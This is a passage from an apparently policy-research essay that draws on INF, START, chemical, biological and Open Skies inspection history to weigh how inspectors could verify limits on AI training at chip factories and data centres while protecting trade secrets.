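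The Soviet inspectors checked only vehicles with loads big enough to contain the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. These vehicles had to use a special road past the inspectors, who measured the cargo. The host could keep making secret products as long as it let the inspectors check the big ones.

At Votkinsk the inspectors also needed to examine permitted missiles. Eight times a year they could have a container opened and measure the missile inside without removing it. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, observed in *The INF Treaty* that his people were "poking around" a Soviet intercontinental missile to verify a treaty about shorter-range ones. The second stage interested them most because it was within six inches of matching the SS-20's.

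Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were not government officials. Harahan says that a defence contractor, Hughes Technical Services, could supply up to 23 of the 30, including engineers, linguists and computer specialists. This kept the new agency small. An AI inspectorate short of engineers might also use contract staff, but a host would probably object to any who came from a rival AI company and planned to return to it.

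Off-duty resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site if their escorts agreed. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, recalled that inspectors had to ask a full day ahead and were often refused. In Utah, the Soviets spoke to local clubs and went to sports events, but could not visit private homes. Friendships formed despite these limits. The Soviet defence ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work with the mostly male Americans, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that some of the contacts led to marriage. Romance is also a traditional way to recruit spies, although the article gives no sign that anyone used these relationships for that.

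### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans wanted to X-ray every missile railcar that left Votkinsk. Their machine, CargoScan, could measure the missile's second stage through the railcar and the container. The treaty allowed such a device at both plants, but the Soviets chose not to install one at Magna. So only the Soviet Union had to let its rival make images of a missile it was still producing.

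CargoScan took far longer to prepare than the fences and cameras. In June 1989, nearly a year after monitoring began, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents and finish its buildings, and the Americans still had to deliver and test the equipment, according to Harahan. That December the two governments agreed on detailed procedures, and in January 1990 American experts declared the machine ready.

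Soviet officials disagreed, and in late February they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. Harahan does not explain why the tapes worried them, but an obvious reason would be that a stored image of a current missile might reveal more than the measurement the treaty required.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Soviets would not move the car into CargoScan, so both sides agreed to hold it in a nearby building under constant American watch while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March plant officials announced that they were taking it away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested, had photographs taken and used the treaty right to have the container opened. Two more missile cars left that day after manual checks but without an X-ray.

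Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister. Delegations from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without weakening the machine's treaty function. The machine was working by the end of March.

Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. It caused less damage than it might have because the Americans had other ways to check. They could measure the cars, open a container and keep a disputed missile in view while diplomats argued. An AI agreement that relied on one complicated device would have no such fallback if the host rejected the device or found a flaw in it.

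The cause of the delays is less clear, but both sides were probably at fault. Scott Ritter, who later became an UNSCOM inspector, worked on the American side at Votkinsk. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* (2017), he mostly blames the United States for failing to provide technical documents and for getting the machine ready late. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that complex American instruments were causing delays and that officials saw some technological "overkill". But the Soviets also still had buildings to finish and approvals to give.

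### Guarding secrets and guarding inspectors

In January 1988 the Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency to send American inspectors abroad and escort Soviet ones. One of its three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence, and the director of the FBI chose the first person to hold that post, Edward Curran. Harahan reports the appointment but says little about the counterintelligence work. According to Ritter, the FBI handled counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States, and its Salt Lake City office covered Magna. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* confirms that the American escorts included counterintelligence officers.

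The Americans also planned to collect intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that the new inspectors' duties included gathering military and industrial information during visits. The Pentagon and the State Department were still arguing over how many intelligence specialists should join each team.

Several American inspectors had backgrounds in intelligence. Lajoie had been a military attaché in Moscow and had commanded a liaison mission in East Germany whose unstated job, Ritter writes, was to spy on Soviet forces. A Soviet sentry had shot dead one of the mission's officers in 1985. Kelley had also served in the mission. The Soviet Union nevertheless admitted both men, who spoke Russian and knew its armed forces. Their experience was useful for spying but also made them good inspectors, and strict escorting allowed the host to accept the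 risk. Much less is public about the Soviet inspectors' intelligence backgrounds.

The American agency also worried that the Soviets would recruit its people. Short visits gave the Soviets little chance to do so, but the residents at Votkinsk would spend weeks or months among Soviet officials. Ritter, then a junior officer, says he drew up a plan to give the residents random polygraph tests and station counterintelligence officers with them. Colonel Douglas Englund, who shared command of the portal operation, called the plan lunacy. According to Ritter, Lajoie settled the dispute by agreeing to take one test himself and then quietly ending the polygraph programme. The counterintelligence posts remained, under Englund's control.

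The polygraph story rests on Ritter's word. Other parts of the memoir can be compared with Harahan's history.

| Ritter's claim | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Curran, from the FBI, ran counterintelligence at the agency | Harahan says the FBI's director selected Curran | Confirmed |
| An advance party reached Votkinsk on 21 June | Harahan agrees, but the year was 1988 and Ritter wrote 1987 | Confirmed except for the year |
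| Its members were the first American inspectors on Soviet soil | Harahan says they became official inspectors when Englund's team joined them | Doubtful |
| Three missiles left without X-rays in March 1990 | Harahan gives the same number | Confirmed |
| A polygraph programme began and soon ended | None beyond Ritter's memoir | Plausible but unconfirmed |

Ritter's memoir is therefore fairly reliable on events but less so on dates and on his own role. He also praises Englund warmly, which may colour his account of the arguments. Harahan worked for the inspection agency, and the government reviewed his manuscript before publication, so his book is a better source for procedures than for security failures.

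### What leaked?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an INF or START inspector stealing a secret, though a government that discovered a theft might have kept it secret to protect the treaty or its own sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) summarises a classified report of more than 160 pages that covered counterintelligence. The committee had also held a closed hearing on the subject.

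Inspectors saw a good deal that the hosts had agreed to show them. Soviet officials first said that the SS-20 was too unstable to leave its container, but they later took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans measure and weigh them. American inspectors also looked inside SS-25 containers, although that missile was legal.

The Soviet Union gave away something else when it chose to destroy 72 of its SS-20s by launching them. Lajoie reports that every one went off on time, with no need for the spare missiles. If the true failure rate had been 4%, an unbroken run of 72 would have been unlikely:

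0.96^72 ≈ 0.05, or about one chance in 20

American analysts gained good evidence about the reliability of a Soviet weapon, although crews may have prepared these missiles with unusual care, and a missile that launches on time can still miss its target. This information was less sensitive than the failure rate of an AI site's chips would be, because the Soviet Union was about to get rid of the missiles, while the AI site's host would plan to keep using the chips.

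### How far missiles resemble AI

Missiles were relatively easy to inspect. Lajoie called them large systems with "a very obvious physical signature". He stressed that satellites and other intelligence were still more important than inspections, because inspectors could visit only declared sites. In its START report, the Senate committee was confident that American intelligence could count heavy bombers and the missiles in silos and on submarines from outside. Inspectors only had to fill in the missing details.

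Portal monitoring could work fairly well at AI chip factories. Inspectors outside a factory could count the chips it shipped without seeing how it made them. They would have to open far more boxes than at Votkinsk, because almost any vehicle can carry a valuable load of chips. At a data centre, monitoring the gate would help them track hardware but not models, because someone could send those out over a network.

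The SS-25 is a closer match for the problem of telling permitted computing from forbidden training, because in both cases inspectors must examine something legal and secret to make sure it is not something banned. At Votkinsk, measuring one missile stage could show the difference, yet the two sides needed 21 months from the start of monitoring to get the X-ray machine running, which is long enough for seven consecutive 90-day training runs.

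In START, the two powers also settled for weaker evidence when better evidence would have exposed too much. The United States wanted monitors at Soviet plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, since satellites could not count mobile missiles in storage. The Soviets resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for concessions that protected its B-1 and B-2 bombers. It also accepted weaker checks on its bombers' weapons, partly to keep Soviet inspectors from getting too close.

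The senators accepted these gaps mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time they voted. They wrote that the same weaknesses would have worried them much more if the country were still united and aggressive. The United States and China would be negotiating over AI while both were strong, so neither could accept as many gaps.

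## How do international inspectorates vet their staff and protect industrial secrets?

The missile inspectors worked for the rival government and mostly visited military sites. Most large AI data centres belong to companies, and an agreement with many members would probably send international officials to inspect them. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already do similar work. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Both visit private plants whose owners often worry more about competitors than foreign armies.

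### Hiring inspectors and refusing them

The IAEA's director general proposes each inspector to the agency's 35-nation board. After the board approves, the agency submits the name to the states where the inspector might work. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access than its standard one, a state that does not object within three months has accepted the inspector. A state can withdraw its acceptance, as Iran did in 2023. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board.

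The OPCW gives hosts a similar veto. The treaty's *General Rules of Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, require the organisation to send every member the names, nationalities, ranks and professional histories of its proposed inspectors. A member has 30 days to reject anyone on the list and need not give a reason. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot remove anyone from the team. A host therefore has time to check the names against its intelligence files, but it cannot delay an inspection by claiming at the last minute that an inspector is a spy.

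Neither organisation has an intelligence service to investigate applicants, so hosts must do much of the counterintelligence vetting themselves. This suits a host better than START's rules, which let it reject a visiting inspector only on narrow grounds. The inspecting side takes on more risk, because a host can use its veto to exclude the best inspectors.

AI inspectorates would also find it harder to recruit than the IAEA and OPCW do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years of service and has lost expertise as a result. With a similar limit, an AI inspectorate would regularly lose people who had seen inside several companies, and those companies' competitors would be the obvious employers for them.

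### Secrecy and its enforcement

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. A state that considers a plant's design especially sensitive can ask inspectors to study the documents on the state's premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

The chemical treaty has more detailed rules. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires every employee to sign a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the following five years. Inspectors may not record information they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs needed only for one plant can be kept locked up there. The organisation must also give a member at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that member's sites. This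 notice extends the host's vetting to office staff, who might see data from many plants without visiting any.

Five years would outlast the value of most algorithmic secrets, but not that of a building's layout.

The OPCW (2019) sorts confidential information into three levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, based on how much damage a leak could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. It recognises that equipment, clothes and personal belongings can carry information out of a plant, as the Soviet visitors' sticky shoes allegedly did. Member states that receive OPCW information are supposed to protect it as well as they protect their own comparable secrets.

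The rules are stricter than the penalties for breaking them. The head of either organisation can discipline an employee and, in a serious case, waive the person's immunity so that a national court can prosecute. But dismissal has little effect on someone who has already left, and a court can try the case only if a law covers the breach and the defendant can be brought before it. The OPCW's annex also frees the organisation from liability for its employees' breaches, so a company whose valuable process was leaked could not expect the OPCW to compensate it. A special commission can hear disputes between the OPCW and a member state, but the company would need its government to take up the case.

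| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Host's right to refuse an inspector | Yes, without giving reasons | Yes, without giving reasons, but not after notice of an inspection |
| Secrecy duty | Its statute forbids disclosure of industrial secrets | Personal agreement, lasting until five years after employment |
| Penalties | Discipline, dismissal, loss of immunity | Discipline, dismissal, loss of immunity |
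| Known breaches | Confidential reports have reached journalists | Two former inspectors disclosed Highly Protected material |

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an inspector from either organisation stealing a company's trade secrets. The OPCW's best-known breach began with a disagreement among its staff. In April 2018 it sent a mission to investigate a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria. One inspector, who had helped the mission in a minor role, wrote a separate engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. A website critical of the OPCW published the assessment in May 2019.

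The OPCW brought in outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the inspector had recruited university professors to help with the assessment, against instructions, and told them the work was official. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but a forensic examination found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector continued to discuss protected material with former colleagues after leaving the organisation.

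The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had given the assessment to the website. Both had left the OPCW and refused to cooperate. The organisation censured them and introduced more training and an annual declaration for all staff. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later awarded one of them €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process, but the tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

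The OPCW was investigating two of its critics, which is a reason for some caution about its account of their motives. The contents of the USB drive are harder to dispute. They show that an organisation with three levels of classification could still lose its most sensitive material to an employee who had strong views and an ordinary storage device. An AI inspector who believed that superiors were covering up a violation would have the same motive to leak.

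### Managed access, step by step

Managed access lets the host limit what inspectors see, whereas a secrecy agreement protects information only after an inspector has it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's most detailed rules on managed access apply to challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure.

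The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Meanwhile, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The convention's text, published by the OPCW, bars both the accuser and the host from taking part in that decision. It also bars their citizens from the inspection team, although the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.

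The two sides then settle the boundary of the site. If the host disputes the boundary in the request, it can take up to 36 hours to bring the team to an alternative one, and the parties can argue there for another 72. The longest possible wait between the minimum notice and entry is therefore:

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours, or five days

At a declared plant, the host must bring the inspection team to the perimeter within 24 hours and, in most cases, let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The same rules could apply to declared AI data centres. Five days would give a host far more time to hide a forbidden training run than the nine hours allowed under the INF Treaty.

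The host must start logging vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, to discourage the removal of evidence. Inspectors then watch the exits and can check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. This exemption matters little at a chemical plant, where equipment such as a reactor vessel is too big to take out in a car, but an employee at a data centre could carry out a whole model on a storage device in a pocket.

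Once the team is at the perimeter, the host gives a briefing and points out areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The host can take several protective measures:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data
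- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of visiting all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

Random selection protects most of the site while leaving the host unsure which parts inspectors will enter. Suppose that a building has 20 rooms and inspectors may choose five. If one room contains forbidden work, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If three rooms do, the chance that they find at least one is:

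1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 60%

The method works better against large violations than small ones, so it would suit a limit on large training runs if inspectors could recognise forbidden training when they entered the right room.

As under the INF protocol, a host that covers something still has to show that it is not hiding a violation. The chemical treaty requires "every reasonable effort to demonstrate" this, and extends the duty to whole rooms and buildings. The host might let an inspector look in from the doorway or propose another method. After the inspection, the host sees a draft of the report and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the version that other governments receive, though the OPCW decides whether to agree.

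Limiting the analysis of samples is probably the best protection on the list, because it reveals little beyond what inspectors need to know. A laboratory that tests only for nerve agents and their residues learns nothing about the company's new pesticide. Logging off computers would be much less useful at an AI site than at a chemical plant, where the screen is usually incidental to the inspection, because a data centre's screens may show the activity that inspectors came to check.

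### Routine visits to companies

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to plants that members have declared, and at many of these the host has the same right to manage access. The provision is in Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) describes what this means in practice for a British company.

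The inspectors' equipment arrives in sealed bags, and British officials check it against an approved list. Two civil servants and an adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort the team of two to four inspectors. The company provides a room that the inspectors lock and seal whenever they leave it. At the end, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives, and nothing leaves the site without the company's consent. The company also reviews the draft report and agrees its classification.

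These inspections are still fairly intrusive. At plants that handle listed chemicals, inspectors compare production, purchases, sales, waste and losses to see whether any material is missing. The method resembles accounting for chip-hours at a data centre, and it gives inspectors business information that a competitor would value. British companies nevertheless accept about ten inspections a year, and most end with all issues resolved.

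The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. If inspectors cannot see enough to rule out forbidden production, they may record an "uncertainty", which other governments could read as a sign that Britain is breaking the treaty. The company could face prosecution for refusing sufficient access. Under similar rules, an AI company would be allowed to cover every rack, but doing so might cause a diplomatic problem for its government.

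### The inspection that nobody has requested

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, attributes such reluctance to political considerations, fear of a retaliatory request and the need to protect intelligence sources. A government must explain its suspicions when it requests an inspection, which may reveal how it learned about the site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that powerful allies often shield the accused. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

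By 2002 eight countries, including Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan, had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop about Britain's trials at its own government sites, where a main aim was to protect secrets. Britain had concluded that no building was too sensitive to give inspectors at least some access, provided that staff prepared the site carefully. Hosts did better when they found the right answer to a question than when they improvised a partial one. Some hosts were so helpful that the inspectors thought they were being led away from something.

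The British conclusion is encouraging for data centres, but the trials are weak evidence about espionage. The visitors were not working for a rival intelligence service, and the hosts did not risk a real accusation. The trial teams had only about ten people, whereas the fictional case at Tucker's workshop, which involved a chemical complex of about 700 acres, needed 30 inspectors. Escorts would have many more people to watch with a team that size. It would also take nearly a third of the OPCW's present inspectors, leaving fewer for the organisation's other work.

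### The conditions the United States set for itself

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires hosts to allow the greatest possible access, subject to their constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, Congress added several restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, including a requirement that the government get a warrant from a judge if a site's owner refuses consent.

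The act requires "a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation" to accompany every team and bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace-safety agency from doing so. Companies therefore get a counterintelligence escort without having to worry that a treaty inspection will lead to fines for unrelated environmental or safety violations. An AI company might want the same protection from officials who enforce copyright, privacy or competition law.

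Under the act, the president must give great weight to suspected terrorism, serious crime or "a risk to the national security or economic well-being of the United States" when deciding whether to reject an inspector. The last criterion would cover almost any talented engineer who might later work for a competitor. Courts cannot review the decision.

The Senate insisted in 1997 that samples stay in the country, and the 1998 act also forbids sending them "for analysis to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The treaty requires at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves a site. Approved American laboratories can do this, but other countries then have to trust analysts who work in the country under suspicion. A Chinese official would probably see the same difficulty if the United States insisted that only American data centres could rerun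 American training jobs.

The act's most serious restriction lets the president refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The treaty lets hosts protect sensitive things inside a site, but it does not let them refuse a challenge inspection. Critics warned that other countries would copy the American exception. If every member claimed it, inspections would take place only where the host did not object. No one has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to breach the treaty by refusing one.

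Companies also needed rules for carrying out the law. The government did not propose its rules on sampling and record-keeping until July 1999, more than two years after the treaty took effect (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999). The Commerce Department published its rules that December (Federal Register, 1999), and inspections of American industry began in 2000.

The United States made a similar exclusion in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which came into force in 2009. It accepts the agency's wider access except where this would expose "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or places and information connected with them. It can also manage inspectors' access where the exclusion does not apply. The law that implements the protocol requires the president to report to Congress before the agency takes environmental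 samples, and again bars safety and environmental regulators from visits to private sites. The Senate also wanted the government to assess vulnerable sites and train their staff in counterintelligence.

This exclusion would do more harm in an AI agreement. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA is not trying to prove that it has no bomb. Washington accepted inspections largely to show other countries that their industries would not be at a disadvantage. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would want to inspect the runs that the other considered most important to its security. An exclusion worded like the nuclear one would let each country keep inspectors away from those runs.

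### The visits to biological plants

Inspections of biological sites went much worse. By January 1991, Britain and the United States had evidence that the Soviet Union had built a huge biological weapons programme, violating a treaty it had helped to write. They sent a joint team to four Soviet institutes that month, and Soviet officials toured four American sites in December. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a junior scientist told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox. Soviet officials quickly contradicted the remark, but it was among the most valuable things the team learned. START's rule that inspectors speak to staff only through an escort might have prevented the exchange.

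In September 1992 the three governments agreed on broader visits, in which teams could go to any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make audio and video recordings. The agreement recognised the need to protect proprietary information but left most of the practical rules to be settled later. British and American teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, officially a producer of animal vaccines, they found hardened buildings and far more capacity than such work seemed to need.

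Russian teams then made return visits, choosing commercial plants as well as government ones. In the United States they visited sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, including one in Indiana where the American government had built a biological weapons plant half a century earlier, during the Second World War. That history gave Russia an arguable reason to choose the site, but it meant Pfizer had to show officials of a recent enemy around a working drug business because of something the government had done. Pfizer had little to gain from the visit, and American drug makers later cited the experience as a reason to oppose routine inspections.

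The visits stopped in 1994, although talks continued for about two more years. Russia wanted equal treatment, including access to Western military sites and to places outside the three countries. The three governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories, and Western teams never got into the main Russian ones. Russia had much to hide, and the reciprocal visits let it shift attention from its own programme to what the West might be doing. Companies found the visits unpleasant because of their trade secrets, but this does not explain why the process collapsed.

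Reciprocity worked better under the INF Treaty than in the biological visits because each side had declared its missile sites in advance. In the biological visits, it gave Russia a reason to pick Western sites for political effect. The United States and China could face the same problem if either had the right to respond to every awkward inspection by inspecting any company it chose in the other country.

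### The rejected bioweapons protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty its first inspection system, with declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States would not support the protocol. He said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

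*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the American decision as one about proprietary information. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied hard against routine visits, and drug companies had strong grounds for concern. A swab from a fermenter might pick up a few living cells of the strain that produces a drug, and a competitor could grow those cells into its own supply. This makes a biological sample more like an algorithmic secret than a missile, because a tiny amount can contain almost everything of value.

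Another reason Mahley gave was that the American government did not think the protocol would catch cheats, because a biological weapons programme can fit into a small building and look like legitimate research. The government also feared that the protocol would put export controls and its own defensive work at risk. In September 2001 the public learned that American agencies had been secretly building a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant to study the threat. Officials considered these projects legal, but inspectors from a rival country might have disagreed.

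The industry's fear for its secrets probably mattered, but more as political support for a decision the government had other reasons to make. European drug companies also disliked parts of the protocol, yet their governments continued to back it. The drafters had also borrowed many of the chemical treaty's safeguards, including penalties for staff who leaked secrets and the possible loss of their immunity. The protocol still failed, which suggests that better secrecy rules were not enough.

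### Why chemical companies said yes

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it exposed them to inspections. They had helped negotiators work out the inspection procedures and had tested them in practice visits. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that inspections would inevitably put some trade secrets at risk, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. British experience since then supports this.

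The chemical companies also had a financial reason to support the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed. For many of them, inspections would have taken time, disrupted work and posed some risk to their products, with very little benefit.

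The narrow scope of chemical inspections probably helped as much as the money. Chemical inspectors can look for listed chemicals, so a company can agree in advance which records and samples will be enough. Biological inspectors would have had to judge whether ordinary-looking research had a hostile purpose, which would have meant examining the research in detail. The penalties for leaks seem less important, because they were about equally weak for chemical and biological companies.

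AI companies resemble drug companies more than makers of bulk chemicals, because their secrets are easy to copy and inspectors may have to interpret research to decide whether it breaks a rule. A treaty could still give AI companies a commercial reason to cooperate, for example by letting members sell advanced chips only to sites that accept inspection. It would be harder to give inspectors a question as narrow as whether a sample contains a banned chemical. Counting chips comes close, but no test can yet sample a data centre's work and show only whether it includes forbidden training.

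## Can both sides trust the same instrument?

Even if engineers invented a test that showed only whether a data centre had run forbidden training, the United States and China would still have to agree on the machine that performed it. The host would fear that the machine recorded more than it reported, and the inspecting side would fear that the host had rigged it to show compliance. American nuclear laboratories have worked on both problems since the late 1980s, because any instrument that can recognise a warhead collects data that could help someone design one.

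### Who had it last?

Certification assures the host that an instrument leaks nothing, and authentication assures the inspectors that its readings are accurate. Either assurance is fairly easy to get alone, because the side that needs it could build the instrument and let no one else touch it. But both sides have to rely on one instrument, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each will want to be the last to examine it in private. If the host goes last, the inspectors will suspect a hidden switch that turns on the green "pass" light for a fake item, and if the inspectors go last, the host will suspect an extra memory chip that records its secrets.

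The host usually has the advantage, because the instrument stays in its building between visits. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, add that the host wants total confidence that nothing leaks, while inspectors settle for "appropriate" confidence in the readings. They expect the host to show restraint because it will be the inspecting side on the next visit and because its rival can veto any design. The prospect of a return visit would restrain a country less if it cared more about protecting its own secrets than about catching the other side cheating.

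The two sides want similar designs. Both prefer a simple device with few functions, parts they can examine, and documents complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. The device should retain no secret information once the power is off. Neither side will accept a black box, meaning a component that only the other side understands.

### Seals, spares and shared readings

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a device, but it cannot keep them out. Good seals contain a random physical pattern that nobody can reproduce, so a cheater cannot replace a broken seal with a copy. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* applies this idea to a whole radiation detector. Laser light shone into the detector scatters in a pattern that depends on its internal structure. The inspector records the patterns for many laser positions before leaving the detector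 with the host. Later, the inspector picks a few of those positions at random, and the host must send back matching patterns. The host can do this only if it still has the original, unaltered detector.

Under joint custody, officials of both countries stay with an object or lock it up so that opening it takes a key from each side, as they did with the equipment that missile inspectors left between visits. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft design from MIRI, would combine the two methods. Cankaya doubts that anyone can guarantee a seal against a capable state whose methods are unknown, so cameras, sensors or guards would also have to watch the equipment.

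Duplicates offer a way around the argument over who goes last. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the instrument together and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random to use and another to take home, where they can pull it apart. The host never has to let them open the copy that will measure its secrets. Suppose that the host supplies ten copies and has rigged five of them. It gets away with this only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a clean one:

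5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%

Rigging five copies gives the host its best odds, and even then it has a 50% chance of sending its rival home with the proof. The same method can protect the host. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspectors could supply the copies and the host could dismantle all but two. If the inspectors had bugged one copy out of ten, that copy would have a 20% chance of surviving.

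An AI agreement might need thousands of seals, cameras and meters, too many for either side to examine them all. If a fraction p of the devices has been altered and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered device is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of devices altered and 300 checked:

P = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result is encouraging because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of devices. But if the host needed to alter only one device out of 10,000, the same 300 checks would have just a 3% chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they open. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that few people have worked out the practical details. Both sides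 also have to guard the chosen copy until the inspection, or the host could swap it.

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to let both sides see the raw data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how American inspectors at Soviet missile bases used neutron readings to tell a permitted SS-25 from a banned SS-20 inside its canister. The method worked because the SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons from both types of canister, and Soviet escorts confirmed the figures. On later visits, inspectors and escorts both recorded the neutron readings and compared them with these benchmarks. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, regardless of the readings.

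The wide margin suited both sides because a crude count could tell one warhead from three while revealing little about how the warhead worked.

### Certified cameras

The Open Skies Treaty applied many of these remedies to aerial cameras. Eisenhower proposed mutual surveillance flights in 1955, and the treaty was signed in 1992 and took effect in 2002. By early 2019, its members had flown 1,426 missions over one another's territory, according to *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019).

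The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. It permits only sensors that every member can buy, so nobody has to accept a rival's secret technology. All members can take part in certifying a new aircraft and its sensors. Covers block the cameras on the way to and from the observation route, and the crew can remove the covers only from outside the plane. The host can inspect the aircraft before take-off and put its own monitors beside the sensor operators. It can also insist that the visitors use a plane it supplies, in which case the visitors can inspect the sensors.

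Any member can obtain the pictures, so the host can see what its rival has collected. Bell and Wier write that no member ever tried to use prohibited technology on a flight. They were campaigning to keep the treaty, but their claim is believable because inspectors practically took the aircraft apart before flights.

The system came under strain when members replaced film with digital cameras. In early 2016, Russia asked to use a digital camera on one of its planes. Vincent Stewart, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital techniques would give Moscow "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases and infrastructure. Brookings' *The case for open skies* reports that officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, saying the new sensors were within the treaty's limits and added no capability beyond the change from film.

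The dispute returned in September 2018, when 23 countries examined a Russian Tu-214 aircraft. Only the United States refused to certify it, although treaty members had approved its digital camera for two other Russian planes in 2016. American officials gave no explanation at the time and changed their position eight days later (Reif 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

Stewart and the State Department could both have been right. Certification showed how much detail the camera could capture, but not what Russian analysts might extract from the pictures with better software. Bell and Wier answer that Russia could process commercial satellite images in the same way, and some of those were sharper than the treaty allowed. That argument would not reassure an AI host, because no company sells readings from inside its data centre. The United States announced in May 2020 that it was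 leaving the treaty over alleged Russian violations. These mainly concerned restrictions on flights, so the cameras were at most a minor cause of the withdrawal.

### Measuring what inspectors may not see

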